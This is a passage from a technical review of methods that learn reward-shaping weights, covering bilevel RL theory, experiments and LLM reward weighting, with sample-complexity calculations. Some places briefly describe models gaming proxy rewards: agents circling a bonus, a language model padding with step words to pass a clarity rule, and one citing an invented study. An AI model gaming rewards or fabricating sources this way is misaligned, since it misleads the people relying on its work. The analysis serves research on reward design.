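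| CartPole, aligned | 487.2 ± 9.4 | 498.9 ± 1.0 | 8.98 ± 0.2 |
| CartPole, misaligned | 475.5 ± 15.5 | 9.04 ± 0.2 | 500 ± 0.0 |
| MountainCar, aligned | 0.99 ± 0.0 | 0.99 ± 0.0 | 0.00 ± 0.0 |
| MountainCar, partly aligned | 0.90 ± 0.1 | 0.63 ± 0.1 | 0.00 ± 0.0 |

BARFI is the only method that does well in every row. It does slightly worse than plain addition with the aligned CartPole proxy and far better with the misaligned one. The second result is more impressive because the agent spends the warm-up training on the misleading sum, which on its own leads to a policy that drops the pole after nine steps. The outer loop still recovers nearly the full return.

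The appendix lists one set of hyperparameters for each environment, with no separate values for good and bad proxies. This is closer to a designer's real situation than Hu and colleagues' CartPole tests, which used different learning rates for helpful and harmful proxies. But the misaligned CartPole proxy, like their harmful one, only needs reversing, so the test is easier.

The potential-based scores need a different explanation. Gupta and colleagues used the proxy itself as the potential, so the agent trained on

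$$r(s,a) + \gamma f(s',a') - f(s,a).$$

A potential that depends on the action loses the guarantee of policy invariance. The paper points out that even when the agent matches the controller on two successive steps, the added reward is negative, which may deter it from good actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is only −0.05. The effect on the return is larger. From step $t$ onwards, the intermediate terms cancel, as in ordinary potential-based shaping, and leave $-f(s_t, a_t)$, so the agent loses 5 for matching the controller and gains 1 for doing the opposite.

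This form of shaping reverses each CartPole proxy and nearly swaps the two scores, from 498.9 and 9.04 with plain addition to 8.98 and 500. The comparison lacks the correction that Behboudian and colleagues identified for DPBA, so the CartPole scores don't show how BARFI compares with a correct potential-based method.

The speed proxy in MountainCar depends only on the state, so the guarantee applies there. Gupta and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping with such a proxy leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged, although it can make the samples noisier. An agent trained this way should therefore learn, on average, like one that sees only the true reward. The table has no row for training on the true reward alone, but the agent with potential-based shaping scored zero, which suggests that an agent without shaping would also have failed to reach the top. If so, BARFI's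 score of 0.90 means that it got something useful from the speed proxy when the true reward was sparse.

### GridWorld and HalfCheetah

The GridWorld experiment has the same structure as the docking robot example. The agent gets 100 for reaching a goal in the opposite corner and 50 each time it enters the centre of the grid. An agent trained on the sum of these rewards learned to circle around the centre, collecting a large proxy return but seldom reaching the goal. An agent trained with BARFI learned to reach the goal, and the weight on the centre bonus became negative, which penalised entering the centre.

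In a second version, the proxy was wrong only in part of the grid. Near the start it rewarded the agent for being far from the goal, and near the goal it rewarded the agent for being close. Over 40 random seeds, BARFI learned weights that cancelled the proxy reward near the start. The scale on the published map of the weights runs from −0.30 to 0.10, so BARFI gave the proxy little weight even where it was right.

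These tests don't isolate the effect of the weights. BARFI could also change the reward for each state, the weight on the true reward and the discount factor. The discount factor fell during training in GridWorld, CartPole and MountainCar, while the agents trained by plain addition kept theirs fixed. A run in which BARFI learned only the weight on the proxy would have shown how much each change contributed.

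The experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, comes close to such a run. The true reward is forward movement, and the proxy is a penalty for torque, $-c\lVert a\rVert^2$. BARFI kept the discount factor and the weight on the true reward fixed, and learned one weight on the penalty and one constant. All the methods learned with the environment's standard penalty. When the penalty was four times as large, simply adding it to the true reward led to no progress, probably because standing still avoids the penalty, but BARFI learned to run. These results are averages over 15 trials.

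Gupta and colleagues also ran a version that differentiated through the recorded policy updates instead of using the implicit gradient. It too learned in both HalfCheetah conditions, so the success there doesn't depend on the implicit gradient. They recommend against this version because its memory and computing time grow with the number of inner updates. The HalfCheetah experiment doesn't show that a learned weight is better than none, because it includes no agent trained on forward movement alone.

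### What convergence theory proves and assumes

Several papers prove that outer loops of this kind converge, meaning that the gradient of the outer objective approaches zero. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose whole reward function comes from human preferences between pairs of recorded behaviours. Changing the reward changes the policy, which changes the behaviours that people are asked to compare. Earlier methods ignored this effect on the comparisons. PARL accounts for it with the same implicit gradient as BARFI, which uses an inverse Hessian.

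The main theorem bounds the average squared gradient after $T$ outer updates by a constant divided by $T$. Chakraborty and colleagues call this a sample complexity, but the proof assumes that the algorithm has the exact expected gradients and Hessians, and the theorem doesn't give the number of episodes each outer update needs.

The proof also assumes that the inner objective has a unique optimum and satisfies the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz* (PL) condition:

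$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \mu\,\big(V^* - V(\theta)\big),$$

where $V$ is the inner objective, $V^*$ its best value and $\mu$ a positive constant. In words, the slope can be small only if the policy is nearly optimal. Chakraborty and colleagues write that common kinds of policy satisfy this condition. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* contradicts them, and the bandit supports the later paper. When a softmax policy picks the second action almost every time, its true return is 0.005 below the best, but its gradient is close to zero.

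Both papers also require the Hessian to be invertible at every policy. This fails even for a policy that chooses between two actions with a single preference, because the return is an S-shaped function of the preference and has zero curvature where the two actions are equally likely. The theorems therefore apply to an easier problem than the one a standard learner faces.

In *PARL*'s experiments, a program generated the preferences from the true reward and added some human-like mistakes. On one simulated walking task and two robot-arm tasks, with five seeds each, PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier preference-learning methods. This is some evidence that accounting for the policy's response to the reward helps. None of the tasks required the outer loop to learn the weight on a given proxy.

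*Penalty-based* methods avoid second derivatives altogether. They replace the requirement that the policy be optimal for the combined reward with a penalty for falling short of the optimum. For a shaping weight, this leads to a simple procedure. Train one policy on the combined reward, and a second on the combined reward plus a small extra share $c$ of the true reward. If $\pi$ is the first policy and $\pi_c$ the second, then

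$$\frac{dJ}{dw} \approx \frac{P(\pi_c) - P(\pi)}{c}.$$

The weight rises if making the true reward count slightly more leads the agent to collect more of the proxy. In the bandit at a temperature of 0.01 and a weight of zero, a share of 0.1 lowers the probability of the second action from 0.3482 to 0.3418. Dividing this change by the share gives an estimate of −0.064, close to the exact −0.059. A smaller share makes the formula more accurate, but the division then magnifies any error in the measured difference.

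The Hessian-free method published in January 2026 runs this procedure in a single loop. It updates both policies, their value estimates and the reward parameters at every iteration, with the smallest steps for the reward parameters. Its entropy bonus gradually shrinks, so the solution approaches that of the problem without it. If several policies are optimal for the combined reward, the shrinking bonus selects the one with the highest entropy.

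With a fixed temperature, the squared gradient shrinks at least as fast as $k^{-1/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $k$ is the number of iterations. Halving the bound takes eight times as many samples. With a shrinking temperature, the rate is $k^{-1/10}$, and halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many. The temperature falls as $k^{-1/20}$ in the proof, so halving it takes about a million times as many iterations. The shrinking-temperature result is reportedly the first such guarantee for the problem without an entropy bonus, but it doesn't suggest a practical training time.

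The guarantee has two further limits for a designer with a sparse true reward. It assumes that every state has at least some minimum probability of being the start of an episode. Some of the docking robot's episodes would then begin right beside the dock, which removes most of the difficulty of finding it. The theorem also guarantees only a point of zero gradient. In the bandit without an entropy bonus, an algorithm could stop at the misleading weight of 0.1 and still satisfy such a guarantee.

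The paper tests its method on two problems. In the first, the outer loop places a goal on a 10-by-10 grid, and the inner loop trains an agent to reach it. The outer objective favours goals near the centre and policies that move down and right. The second preference is strong enough that the best place for the goal is the bottom-right corner, which the method found. Versions with a fixed entropy bonus found worse solutions, and a version that ran a long inner loop before each outer update did worse than the single loop. So training the policy for longer between updates takes more data, even when it makes each outer gradient more accurate.

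The second experiment trained a small language model to write cheerful tweets, with a rule-based sentiment program in place of human judges. The method did better than the usual procedure of training a reward model first and then the language model. But the researchers set the entropy bonus to zero, so the result is little evidence for the new part of the theory. They list reward shaping as an application but don't test it.

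### Comparing trained policies without a gradient

A method that compares returns at different weights, instead of following the gradient, can still work when the outer objective has a flat stretch. In the bandit, a designer could train one agent with a weight of zero and another with a weight of 0.1 and find that the first ends with the higher true return. Such comparisons also work with any learner, since nothing has to be differentiable.

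Population-based training makes many of these comparisons at once. Several agents train in parallel, each with its own reward weights, and weaker agents periodically copy the parameters and reward weights of stronger ones, with small random changes. In 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues used this approach to train agents to play Capture the Flag in a video game. Each agent learned from its own weighted rewards for events in the game, while the outer loop selected for winning matches.

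*ORSO* (2024) introduces a method that allocates training time more selectively. It generates a set of candidate shaping rewards and gives each one its own policy. At every step, the method uses a selection rule to pick one candidate, trains that candidate's policy a little further and evaluates it on the true reward. It then updates the candidate's estimated return, selection count and confidence interval. Promising candidates can thus get more training, and the designer doesn't have to train every policy to the end.

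Early comparisons can still favour a misleading proxy. Starting from the uniform policy in the bandit, true return at first rises about two and a half times as fast with a weight of 0.1 as with a weight of zero, because the proxy quickly steers the agent away from the third action. A selection rule that discarded the slower candidate at that stage would keep the weight of 0.1, which leads to the worse final policy. Avoiding this requires training slower candidates long enough to show whether they catch up.

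## How are reward weights learned when training language models?

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text written so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one response. Training often combines several rewards. A program may check the final answer, a rule may reward brevity, and another model may score each reasoning step. Since 2025, several methods have learned the weights on such rewards during training.

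These methods differ most in what the outer loop maximizes. Some maximize a separate measure of the true goal, such as the share of correct answers on held-out problems. Others maximize the sum of the same rewards they weight. This can balance several goals the designer wants, but it cannot show that one of the rewards is misleading.

### Dynamic reward weighting

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, wanted a model's answers to maths problems to be correct, short and clear. A rule gives 0 or 1 for each goal. An answer is correct if it matches the known solution, short if it compares well with the average length of earlier responses, and clear if it contains step words such as "first" and "second". If $J_i$ is the expected value of reward $i$, the problem is

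$$\max_w \sum_i J_i\big(\theta^*(w)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(w) \in \arg\max_\theta \sum_i w_i J_i(\theta).$$

With equal weights, the inner and outer objectives differ only by a constant factor, so here too learned weights can help only by improving how training proceeds.

Lu and colleagues solve the problem greedily, looking one policy update ahead. This gives each reward an influence score,

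$$I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k ,$$

and the method multiplies each weight by $\exp(c\,I_i)$, where $c$ sets the speed, then rescales the weights to add up to one. A reward gains weight if its push also raises the other rewards. It also gains weight if its own gradient is large, because the sum includes $\|\nabla J_i\|^2$.

The main tests compared learned weights with three sets of fixed weights for training Qwen3-8B on the Math500 problems. With the training algorithm GRPO, learned weights gave 83.6% accuracy, 650 tokens per response and a clarity score of 0.98. The most accurate fixed weights gave the same accuracy with 831 tokens and a clarity score of 0.95. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, learned weights reached 80.2% accuracy and fixed weights at most 76.4%. With a third algorithm, RLOO, one set of fixed weights was a percentage point more accurate than the learned weights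 but gave longer responses. All figures are averages over the checkpoints on each run's *Pareto front*, meaning those that no other checkpoint beat on one goal without losing on another.

For these runs, Lu and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule and effectively switched off clipping, which normally limits the size of each policy update. In a separate set of GRPO runs with clipping on, fixed weights that favoured brevity and clarity gave 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.97. The learned weights gave almost exactly the same result, so their advantage may depend on the training settings.

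The weight on brevity fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Lu and colleagues explain that the model learned brevity quickly and needed less training on it. A weight can therefore fall even when nothing is wrong with the reward. Their convergence theorem also bounds the ratio between any two weights, so under its assumptions the method never drops a reward altogether.

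### A length bonus and a rare correctness check

Suppose a model can answer each problem briefly or at length. Brief answers are correct with probability 0.02 and long ones with probability 0.01. The designer considers long answers thorough and also gives each one a bonus of 1. If $q$ is the probability of a long answer, the expected correctness is $0.02 - 0.01q$ and the expected bonus is $q$. The model has a single preference between the two kinds of answer and starts at $q = 0.5$. The table applies the influence formula with two outer objectives.

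| Reward | Its gradient | Influence if the outer loop maximizes the sum | Influence if it maximizes correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −0.0025 | −0.0006 | +0.000006 |
| Length bonus | +0.25 | +0.0619 | −0.000625 |

With the same model, rewards and formula, weight moves from the correctness check to the length bonus when the outer loop maximizes the sum, and the other way when it maximizes correctness.

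More data would not correct the first result. A long answer earns 1.01 in total on average and a brief one 0.02, so always answering at length is the right solution to the problem as the designer stated it. Brief answers would score higher if the bonus were below 0.01, but the designer would already have to know roughly how much the bonus should count to choose such a number. The scales of the rewards in the outer sum are therefore a second set of weights, which the method doesn't learn.

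This isn't a fault if the designer wants what each reward measures for its own sake, as Lu and colleagues want short answers. Their clarity rule is more doubtful, because a model can satisfy it by adding "first" and "second" to a muddled argument, and the outer loop would count that as an improvement.

### Weights from reward models and rubrics

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network to propose reward weights for each prompt. The rewards come from *reward models*, networks that score responses for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The method, called MEAL, gives the language model the proposed weights as an extra input near its last layer. It then trains the model to make the top-scoring 70% of its responses more likely.

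The weight network then learns from two terms. One makes the selected responses more likely under the proposed weights. The other pulls the proposed weights towards a reference computed from the reward models' scores $r_k$:

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{\exp(r_k/0.5)}{\sum_l \exp(r_l/0.5)} .$$

The gradient reaches the weight network through the language model's extra input. As with Hu and colleagues' explicit mapping, this gradient doesn't measure how training on different weights would change the policy.

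Neither term contains a true signal separate from the reward models. The reference weights can even favour a faulty reward model. If a response scores 2 on one quality and 0 on another, the first quality gets a reference weight of 0.98, so a reward model that gives high scores too easily would gain weight.

The tests used Qwen3-0.6B to summarize Reddit posts and Qwen3-4B as a conversational assistant. On 2,000 test prompts per task, MEAL mostly achieved better trade-offs between the reward scores than the competing methods. One of these was Rewarded Soups, which trains a separate model for each reward and averages the models' parameters. In one of the summarization comparisons, MEAL and Rewarded Soups performed about equally well. The scores came from the same reward models used in training, so the tests don't show whether the responses were better by any other standard. In an ablation, learning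 the weights worked best, while taking them directly from the normalized scores did worse than choosing them at random.

MEAL's outer loop does not check whether a study the model cites exists, so the scores can miss a made-up one. In one published example, someone asks whether it is true that touring musicians are never faithful. With full weight on helpfulness, the model largely agrees and says an unnamed study found musicians twice as likely to have affairs. With full weight on harmlessness, it calls the claim an exaggeration.

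Rubrics raise the same problem, because they are checklists of criteria for a good response, each with its own weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained models on rubrics and left learned weights for future work. *MetaRubric* (2026) adjusts the weights after each stage of training, giving more to groups of criteria that the model often fails. It also limits the credit for a criterion when the response lacks the required content or evidence. Shifting weight towards failures concentrates training on skills the model lacks, but a criterion with a high failure rate isn't necessarily important. For example, this rule increases the weight of a badly written criterion if good answers fail it.

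### Weights learned from verified answers

AMFT, by He and colleagues, does have a separate true signal. It trains a model partly by imitation of worked solutions, with weight $\mu$, and partly by reinforcement learning on correct answers, with weight $1-\mu$. The outer loop maximizes the share of correct answers on a validation set. If $g_{\text{im}}$ and $g_{\text{RL}}$ are the directions in which the two parts push the policy, the one-step derivative is

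$$\frac{dJ_{\text{val}}}{d\mu} \approx \alpha\,\nabla J_{\text{val}} \cdot \big(g_{\text{im}} - g_{\text{RL}}\big).$$

Because the weights add up to one, the weight on imitation increases only if imitation improves validation accuracy faster than reinforcement learning does, so it can decrease even while imitation helps. The method also keeps $\mu$ between 0.05 and 0.95, so a harmful set of solutions would always have some influence.

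A second term adjusts $\mu$ according to the policy's entropy to keep training stable. He et al. write that high entropy should increase imitation, but the formula as printed reduces imitation when entropy is high.

After 500 steps of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMFT averaged 61.3% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 54.6% for imitation followed by reinforcement learning and 48.9% for reinforcement learning alone. SRFT, which uses an entropy rule to balance imitation and reinforcement learning, reported 59.5%. On three tests of general reasoning, AMFT scored 63.3% and SRFT 62.5%.

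The ablation gives less support to the meta-gradient. The maths average was 57.0% with only the entropy term and 55.0% with only the meta-gradient, which is about what the two-stage method scored. The two terms together did better than either alone, but the ablation had no variant with a fixed $\mu$, so it doesn't show how much a learned weight improves on a well-chosen constant.

The published settings also make the size of the effect hard to explain. AMFT computes the meta-gradient every 20 steps, or 25 times in a run, and multiplies it by a learning rate of 0.0001. Even without the factor $\alpha$, which is one millionth, an inner product of 1 each time would move $\mu$ by only 0.0025 over the run. Either the gradients were very large, or the program rescaled them in a way the paper doesn't describe.

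A simpler way to use verified answers is to try several fixed weights. *SCRIBE* (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B and a *process reward*, which scores intermediate steps of the model's work. The weights on the process and outcome rewards added up to one.

| Benchmark | Process weight 0.1 | Process weight 0.3 | Process weight 0.5 | Process weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.1 | 95.8 | 91.0 | 82.7 |
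| AIME25 | 51.7 | 63.3 | 51.7 | 33.4 |
| Tool use (BFCL) | 33.3 | 51.3 | 36.1 | 29.9 |

Four training runs were enough to show that a weight of 0.3 was much better than 0.7, and a learned weight should have to outperform the best weight found by such a search. But changing the weights doesn't always have a predictable effect. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to produce formal descriptions of workflows, and found that changing the reward weights failed to steer a Llama model and only partly steered a Qwen model.

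*DreamPRM* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns weights one stage earlier, while training the process reward model. The training data come from 15 datasets of questions with images, and each dataset gets a weight. The label for a reasoning step is the fraction of sampled continuations from that step that reach the right answer. The inner loop trains the reward model on the weighted data. On a separate set of questions, the outer loop combines the model's step scores into one score for each solution and compares that score with whether the final answer was correct. It then updates the dataset weights by backpropagating through five inner updates.

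The reward model then chose the best of eight solutions from an eight-billion-parameter model. Over five benchmarks, accuracy averaged 54.4% with learned dataset weights, 52.3% with an unweighted reward model and 50.5% with no selection. The learned weight was 0.55 for a dataset of easy diagram questions and 1.49 for one of harder science questions. These results suggest that verified answers can identify the more useful training data. But Cao and colleagues didn't train a policy on the resulting reward, so they didn't test whether a policy would exploit its errors.

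A follow-up, *DreamPRM-1.5* (2025), gives each training example its own weight. A direct implementation of the two loops often diverged or oscillated, which the paper attributes to the loops changing at different speeds.

The closest counterpart to BiPaRS is *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026). In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. This gives the student feedback on every token, but following that feedback may not always lead to better answers. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* gives each token's contribution a weight, which can be negative, and chooses the weights to maximize the student's reward after the update.

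*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) avoids differentiating the policy update. A language model proposes whole reward programs, a policy trains on each one, and the outer loop raises the probability of programs whose policies do well on validation data. This flexibility makes the gradient noisier, as it does in Pappalardo and colleagues' method.

| Method | What it weights | What guides the weights | Separate true signal? |
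|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic reward weighting | Accuracy, brevity, clarity | Sum of the same rewards | No |
| MEAL | Reward models | Selected responses and the same models' scores | No |
| *MetaRubric* | Groups of criteria | Failure rates on the criteria | No |
| AMFT | Imitation and reinforcement | Correct validation answers, plus entropy | Yes |
| *DreamPRM* | Training datasets | Correctness of final answers | Yes |
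| *Reward-Aligned Distillation* | Teacher's signal at each token | Student's reward after the update | Yes, if that reward is the true one |
| *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning* | Whole reward programs | Validation performance | Yes |

### Differences from control tasks

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, changes what a reward weight does. The algorithm samples a group of responses to the same prompt and, as *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) sets out, replaces each reward $r_i$ by

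$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \xi},$$

where $\xi$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every reward in the group by the same number leaves $\tilde r_i$ practically unchanged.

In the length bonus example with groups of eight responses and $q = 0.5$, about 89% of groups contain no correct answer. Only the bonus varies in those groups, so the division cancels its weight, and a weight of 0.005 pushes the model towards long answers as strongly as a weight of 1. As a result, even at 0.005, the average push towards long answers is more than 60 times as strong as the push towards brief ones. Without the division, that weight would be harmless, because the higher success rate of brief answers would outweigh the bonus.

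An outer loop that gradually lowers the weight would therefore make little difference until the weight was almost zero. In groups without a correct answer, the derivative of the update with respect to the weight is also practically zero, so these groups contribute almost nothing to the meta-gradient. Normalizing each reward separately before applying the weights would restore the weights' effect.

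*GradAlign* (2026) proves that when the reward is 0 or 1, as it is when only correctness is rewarded, group normalization changes the size of the expected gradient for each problem but not its direction. The proof doesn't extend to general numerical rewards, so it doesn't cover correctness plus a bonus.

Lu and colleagues also tested a method that multiplies all rewards by a number between 0.5 and 2, depending on whether the latest checkpoint extended the Pareto front. In standard GRPO, this number should also cancel, leaving the method almost identical to fixed weights. Yet in one comparison the two differed by 1.8 percentage points of accuracy and 82 tokens. If the program used the standard formula, this suggests that differences of that size can arise between runs by chance.

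Second derivatives of a model with billions of parameters take far too much computation, which is part of the appeal of methods that avoid them, such as the Hessian-free actor-critic. Even the one-step rule needs a separate gradient for each reward. Lu and colleagues save time by computing these gradients only in the model's middle layers, but the full inner product is a sum over all layers, so their partial sum could have the opposite sign from the full one.

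Training runs are also short. AMFT makes 25 meta-gradient updates, while Zheng and colleagues updated their lifetime reward 200,000 times. But the true reward in these tests is rarely sparse. Lu and colleagues' models solved roughly 80% of the problems, and a program could check every answer, so the outer loop could get much more information than the docking robot's outer loop could.

Verified problems are still limited, and an outer loop that reuses the same validation set may overfit to it. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the average reward on 40 validation prompts rose from about 0.85 to 0.91 between steps 50 and 150 of a GRPO run, but the rate of unsafe answers in ordinary chat did not detectably fall in separate tests.

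## How many true returns does it take to learn the right weight?

The bandit calculations so far used exact gradients. An agent has to estimate them from episodes, and when successes are rare, the agent may need thousands of episodes just to learn whether the weight should go up or down.

### Noise in the meta-gradient

Suppose the agent knows the proxy gradient $\nabla P$ exactly and estimates the true gradient from $n$ episodes as $\hat g$. Its one-step meta-gradient is $\alpha\,\hat g \cdot \nabla P$, with variance

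$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\alpha^2}{n}\; \nabla P^\top\, \Sigma\, \nabla P ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the policy gradient from a single episode. All the noise in the true gradient along the proxy's direction therefore reaches the weight. A smaller step size $\alpha$ shrinks the noise and the signal equally.

The same holds for longer inner loops. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) derives a meta-gradient whose main part still contains the ordinary policy gradient as a factor.

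With the simplest policy gradient, a batch without a success gives a meta-gradient of exactly zero. If the docking robot succeeds once in 1,000 episodes on average, the chance that a batch of 1,000 contains no success is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. Another 37% of batches contain exactly one success, and the robot's actions in that one episode determine which way the weight moves. Batches must have about 3,000 episodes before fewer than 5% of them contain no success.

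### Sampled successes in the bandit

Take the three-action bandit at the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0), where the exact derivative is −0.000625 and the weight should fall. The proxy gradient is (−0.25, 0.25, 0). If the agent picks the first action and succeeds, the estimated true gradient for that episode is (0.5, −0.5, 0), and its inner product with the proxy gradient is −0.25. A success with the second action contributes +0.25, and a failure contributes nothing. For one episode, with $\alpha = 1$,

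$$\text{mean} = 0.5 \times 0.02 \times (-0.25) + 0.5 \times 0.015 \times 0.25 = -0.000625,$$

$$\text{variance} \approx 0.0175 \times 0.25^2 \approx 0.00109 .$$

The standard deviation is 0.033, or 53 times the mean. For the mean to lie two standard errors from zero, the agent needs

$$n = \frac{4 \times 0.00109}{0.000625^2} \approx 11{,}200 \text{ episodes}.$$

Counting successes gives the same answer. In 11,200 episodes, the agent tries each action about 5,600 times and can expect 112 successes with the first and 84 with the second. The expected difference is 28, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{112 + 84} = 14$.

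In 100 episodes, the agent averages one success with the first action and 0.75 with the second. The estimate moves the weight the right way about 40% of the time, the wrong way 27% of the time, and not at all 33% of the time. About half of the batches that leave the weight unchanged contain no successes, and the rest contain equal numbers for the two actions. If both step sizes are 1, each success in a batch of 100 episodes moves the weight by 0.0025, so two successes with the second action can take the weight from zero to the harmful threshold of 0.005.

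Estimating the proxy gradient as well adds little to this noise, because the proxy gives a reward in half of the episodes. With 100 episodes, the estimated proxy gradient is typically off by about 10%, while the error from the true rewards is more than five times the derivative.

### After the proxy has won

Suppose the agent has kept training on a misleading weight and now picks the second action in 99% of episodes and the first in 1%. The first action is still better, but it succeeds only once in 50 attempts, so the agent sees it succeed about once in 5,000 episodes.

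The proxy gradient at this policy is (−0.0099, 0.0099, 0). A success with the first action now contributes −0.0196, and a success with the second contributes +0.0002. The mean is

$$0.01 \times 0.02 \times (-0.0196) + 0.99 \times 0.015 \times 0.0002 \approx -0.00000098 ,$$

using unrounded contributions. The variance is about $7.7 \times 10^{-8}$, so two standard errors take $4 \times 7.7 \times 10^{-8} / (9.8 \times 10^{-7})^2$, or about 320,000 episodes. The table compares this with other stages of training.

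| Policy | Exact derivative | Standard deviation per episode | Episodes for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | +0.00037 | 0.018 | 9,600 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | −0.000625 | 0.033 | 11,200 |
| (0.1, 0.9, 0) | −0.000081 | 0.0075 | 35,000 |
| (0.01, 0.99, 0) | −0.00000098 | 0.00028 | 320,000 |

The weight becomes harder to correct as the policy settles on the proxy's action, because the agent collects less and less evidence about the alternative. The derivative also shrinks, so each update would barely change the weight even if its sign were correct. With both step sizes at 1 and the policy held fixed, lowering the weight from 0.02 to 0.005 would take about 15,000 exact updates.

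At this stage, a small batch usually pushes the weight in the wrong direction. About 76% of batches of 100 episodes contain successes with the second action only and push the weight slightly up. About 22% contain no success. The remaining 2% contain a success with the first action and push the weight down by far more. The average push is in the right direction, but an agent may train for a long time before it gets a batch that pushes the weight down.

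### Wrong labels and unscored episodes

Suppose a faulty sensor flips 5% of the true rewards at random, turning successes into failures and failures into successes. An action with success rate $p$ then has a recorded rate of $0.05 + 0.9p$, which is 0.068 for the first action and 0.0635 for the second. At the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0), the mean derivative shrinks by a tenth, to −0.00056, while the variance grows almost fourfold, to 0.0041. The number of episodes needed rises from 11,200 to about 52,000. If the agent picks the second action 99% of the time, the number rises from 320,000 to about 1.4 million.

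A 5% error rate does so much damage because failures are so common that about three in four recorded successes are really failures. Recorded successes are therefore worth checking a second time, counting only those that pass both checks. If the two checks' errors are independent, this reduces the requirement from 52,000 episodes to about 14,400, with about 15,400 checks in total. The second check would not help if the sensor always repeated the same error.

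Episodes without a score contribute nothing to the estimate. If experts score 20 randomly chosen runs in every 10,000, as for the hospital robot, 11,200 scores take 5.6 million runs. Graded scores can be more informative than a rare success. When a policy chooses equally often between two actions whose average scores differ by $\delta$, and scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the two sample averages has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The number of scores needed is then

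$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} .$$

With a standard deviation of one point, the difference of 0.1 points that 20 scores were too few to detect takes 1,600.

Experts can score fewer runs if they choose which ones to score. When the agent picks the second action 99% of the time, most scores of randomly chosen runs are for an action whose success rate the designer already knows well. Scoring 5,500 runs of each action would be enough if the designer averages the scores for each action separately. The agent would need about 550,000 runs to try the first action that often, but the experts would score only 11,000 of them. In a longer task, it is harder to tell in advance which runs contain the decisive choice.

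### More weights, more data

Learning a separate weight for each situation multiplies the number of episodes needed. If the situations behind the docking robot's 400 weights were equally common, and each weight were as hard to judge as the bandit's, the robot would need about 4.5 million episodes to put every derivative two standard errors from zero. Even then, about nine of the 400 estimates would have the wrong sign. For a 95% chance of getting all 400 signs right, each derivative would have to be about 3.7 standard errors from zero, which would take about 15 million episodes.

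Evolution strategies, which randomly perturb the learned settings and compare the resulting returns, face similar growth, and Vuorio and colleagues note that the number of samples they need grows linearly with the number of parameters. Having several true objectives also adds noise. *Variance Reduced Policy Gradient Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives an error bound that falls in proportion to the number of episodes, but its constants can grow with the cube of the number of objectives. The bound doesn't concern shaping weights, but it would matter to a designer whose true return combines several goals.

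Theoretical sample bounds for a whole training run are steeper than for the bandit's sign test. They usually count the samples needed to reduce the average squared gradient of the outer objective to $\varepsilon$. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a rate of $\varepsilon^{-3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and describes it as the first such bound for policies with adjustable parameters. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* improves this to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, with about $1/\varepsilon$ outer updates and $1/\varepsilon$ samples in each batch.

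Because $\varepsilon$ refers to a squared gradient, a derivative half as large requires an $\varepsilon$ a quarter as large, which multiplies the newer bound by 16 and the older one by 64. In the sign test, halving the derivative at the same variance multiplies the number of returns needed by four.

The inner loop also uses data. The algorithm in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) runs a complete inner training loop for every outer update and also collects samples for the outer gradient.

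### Measured noise in longer inner loops

An outer loop can reduce short-horizon bias by differentiating through several policy updates instead of one. In *One Step at a Time*, Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021) measured how much noise this adds to the meta-gradient. Their agent played Snake on a 12-by-12 grid, earning a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit. The outer loop learned the discount factor, the parameter $\lambda$, and the weights on two terms of the training loss. At 300 points during training, the researchers calculated 96 meta-gradients and recorded their spread.

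| Policy updates looked ahead | Final return | Standard deviation of the meta-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| 3, mixed | 115 | 1.7 |
| 5, mixed | 113 | 2.6 |

The standard deviations are relative to the one-step version. Looking three steps ahead gave better returns than looking one step ahead, but looking ten steps ahead did not. The mixed versions average the meta-gradients for one step, two steps and so on, with more weight on the shorter ones (0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 in the three-step mixture). Mixing maintained the return and cut the standard deviation from 4.6 to 1.7, so the variance fell by a factor of about seven. The abstract gives a factor of three, which is closer to the drop in standard deviation.

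The returns are averages over only three random seeds. With one step, the standard deviation between seeds was 28, so the 18-point gain over fixed settings could be due to chance. The differences in noise are much larger and increase steadily with the number of steps.

A second experiment suggests that noise caused the decline. Bonnet and colleagues returned to Xu and colleagues' chain of alternating fixed and random rewards and averaged 256 meta-gradients before each outer update. With this averaging, looking further ahead led to faster learning and better predictions. They say that averaging this many meta-gradients is possible only in toy problems.

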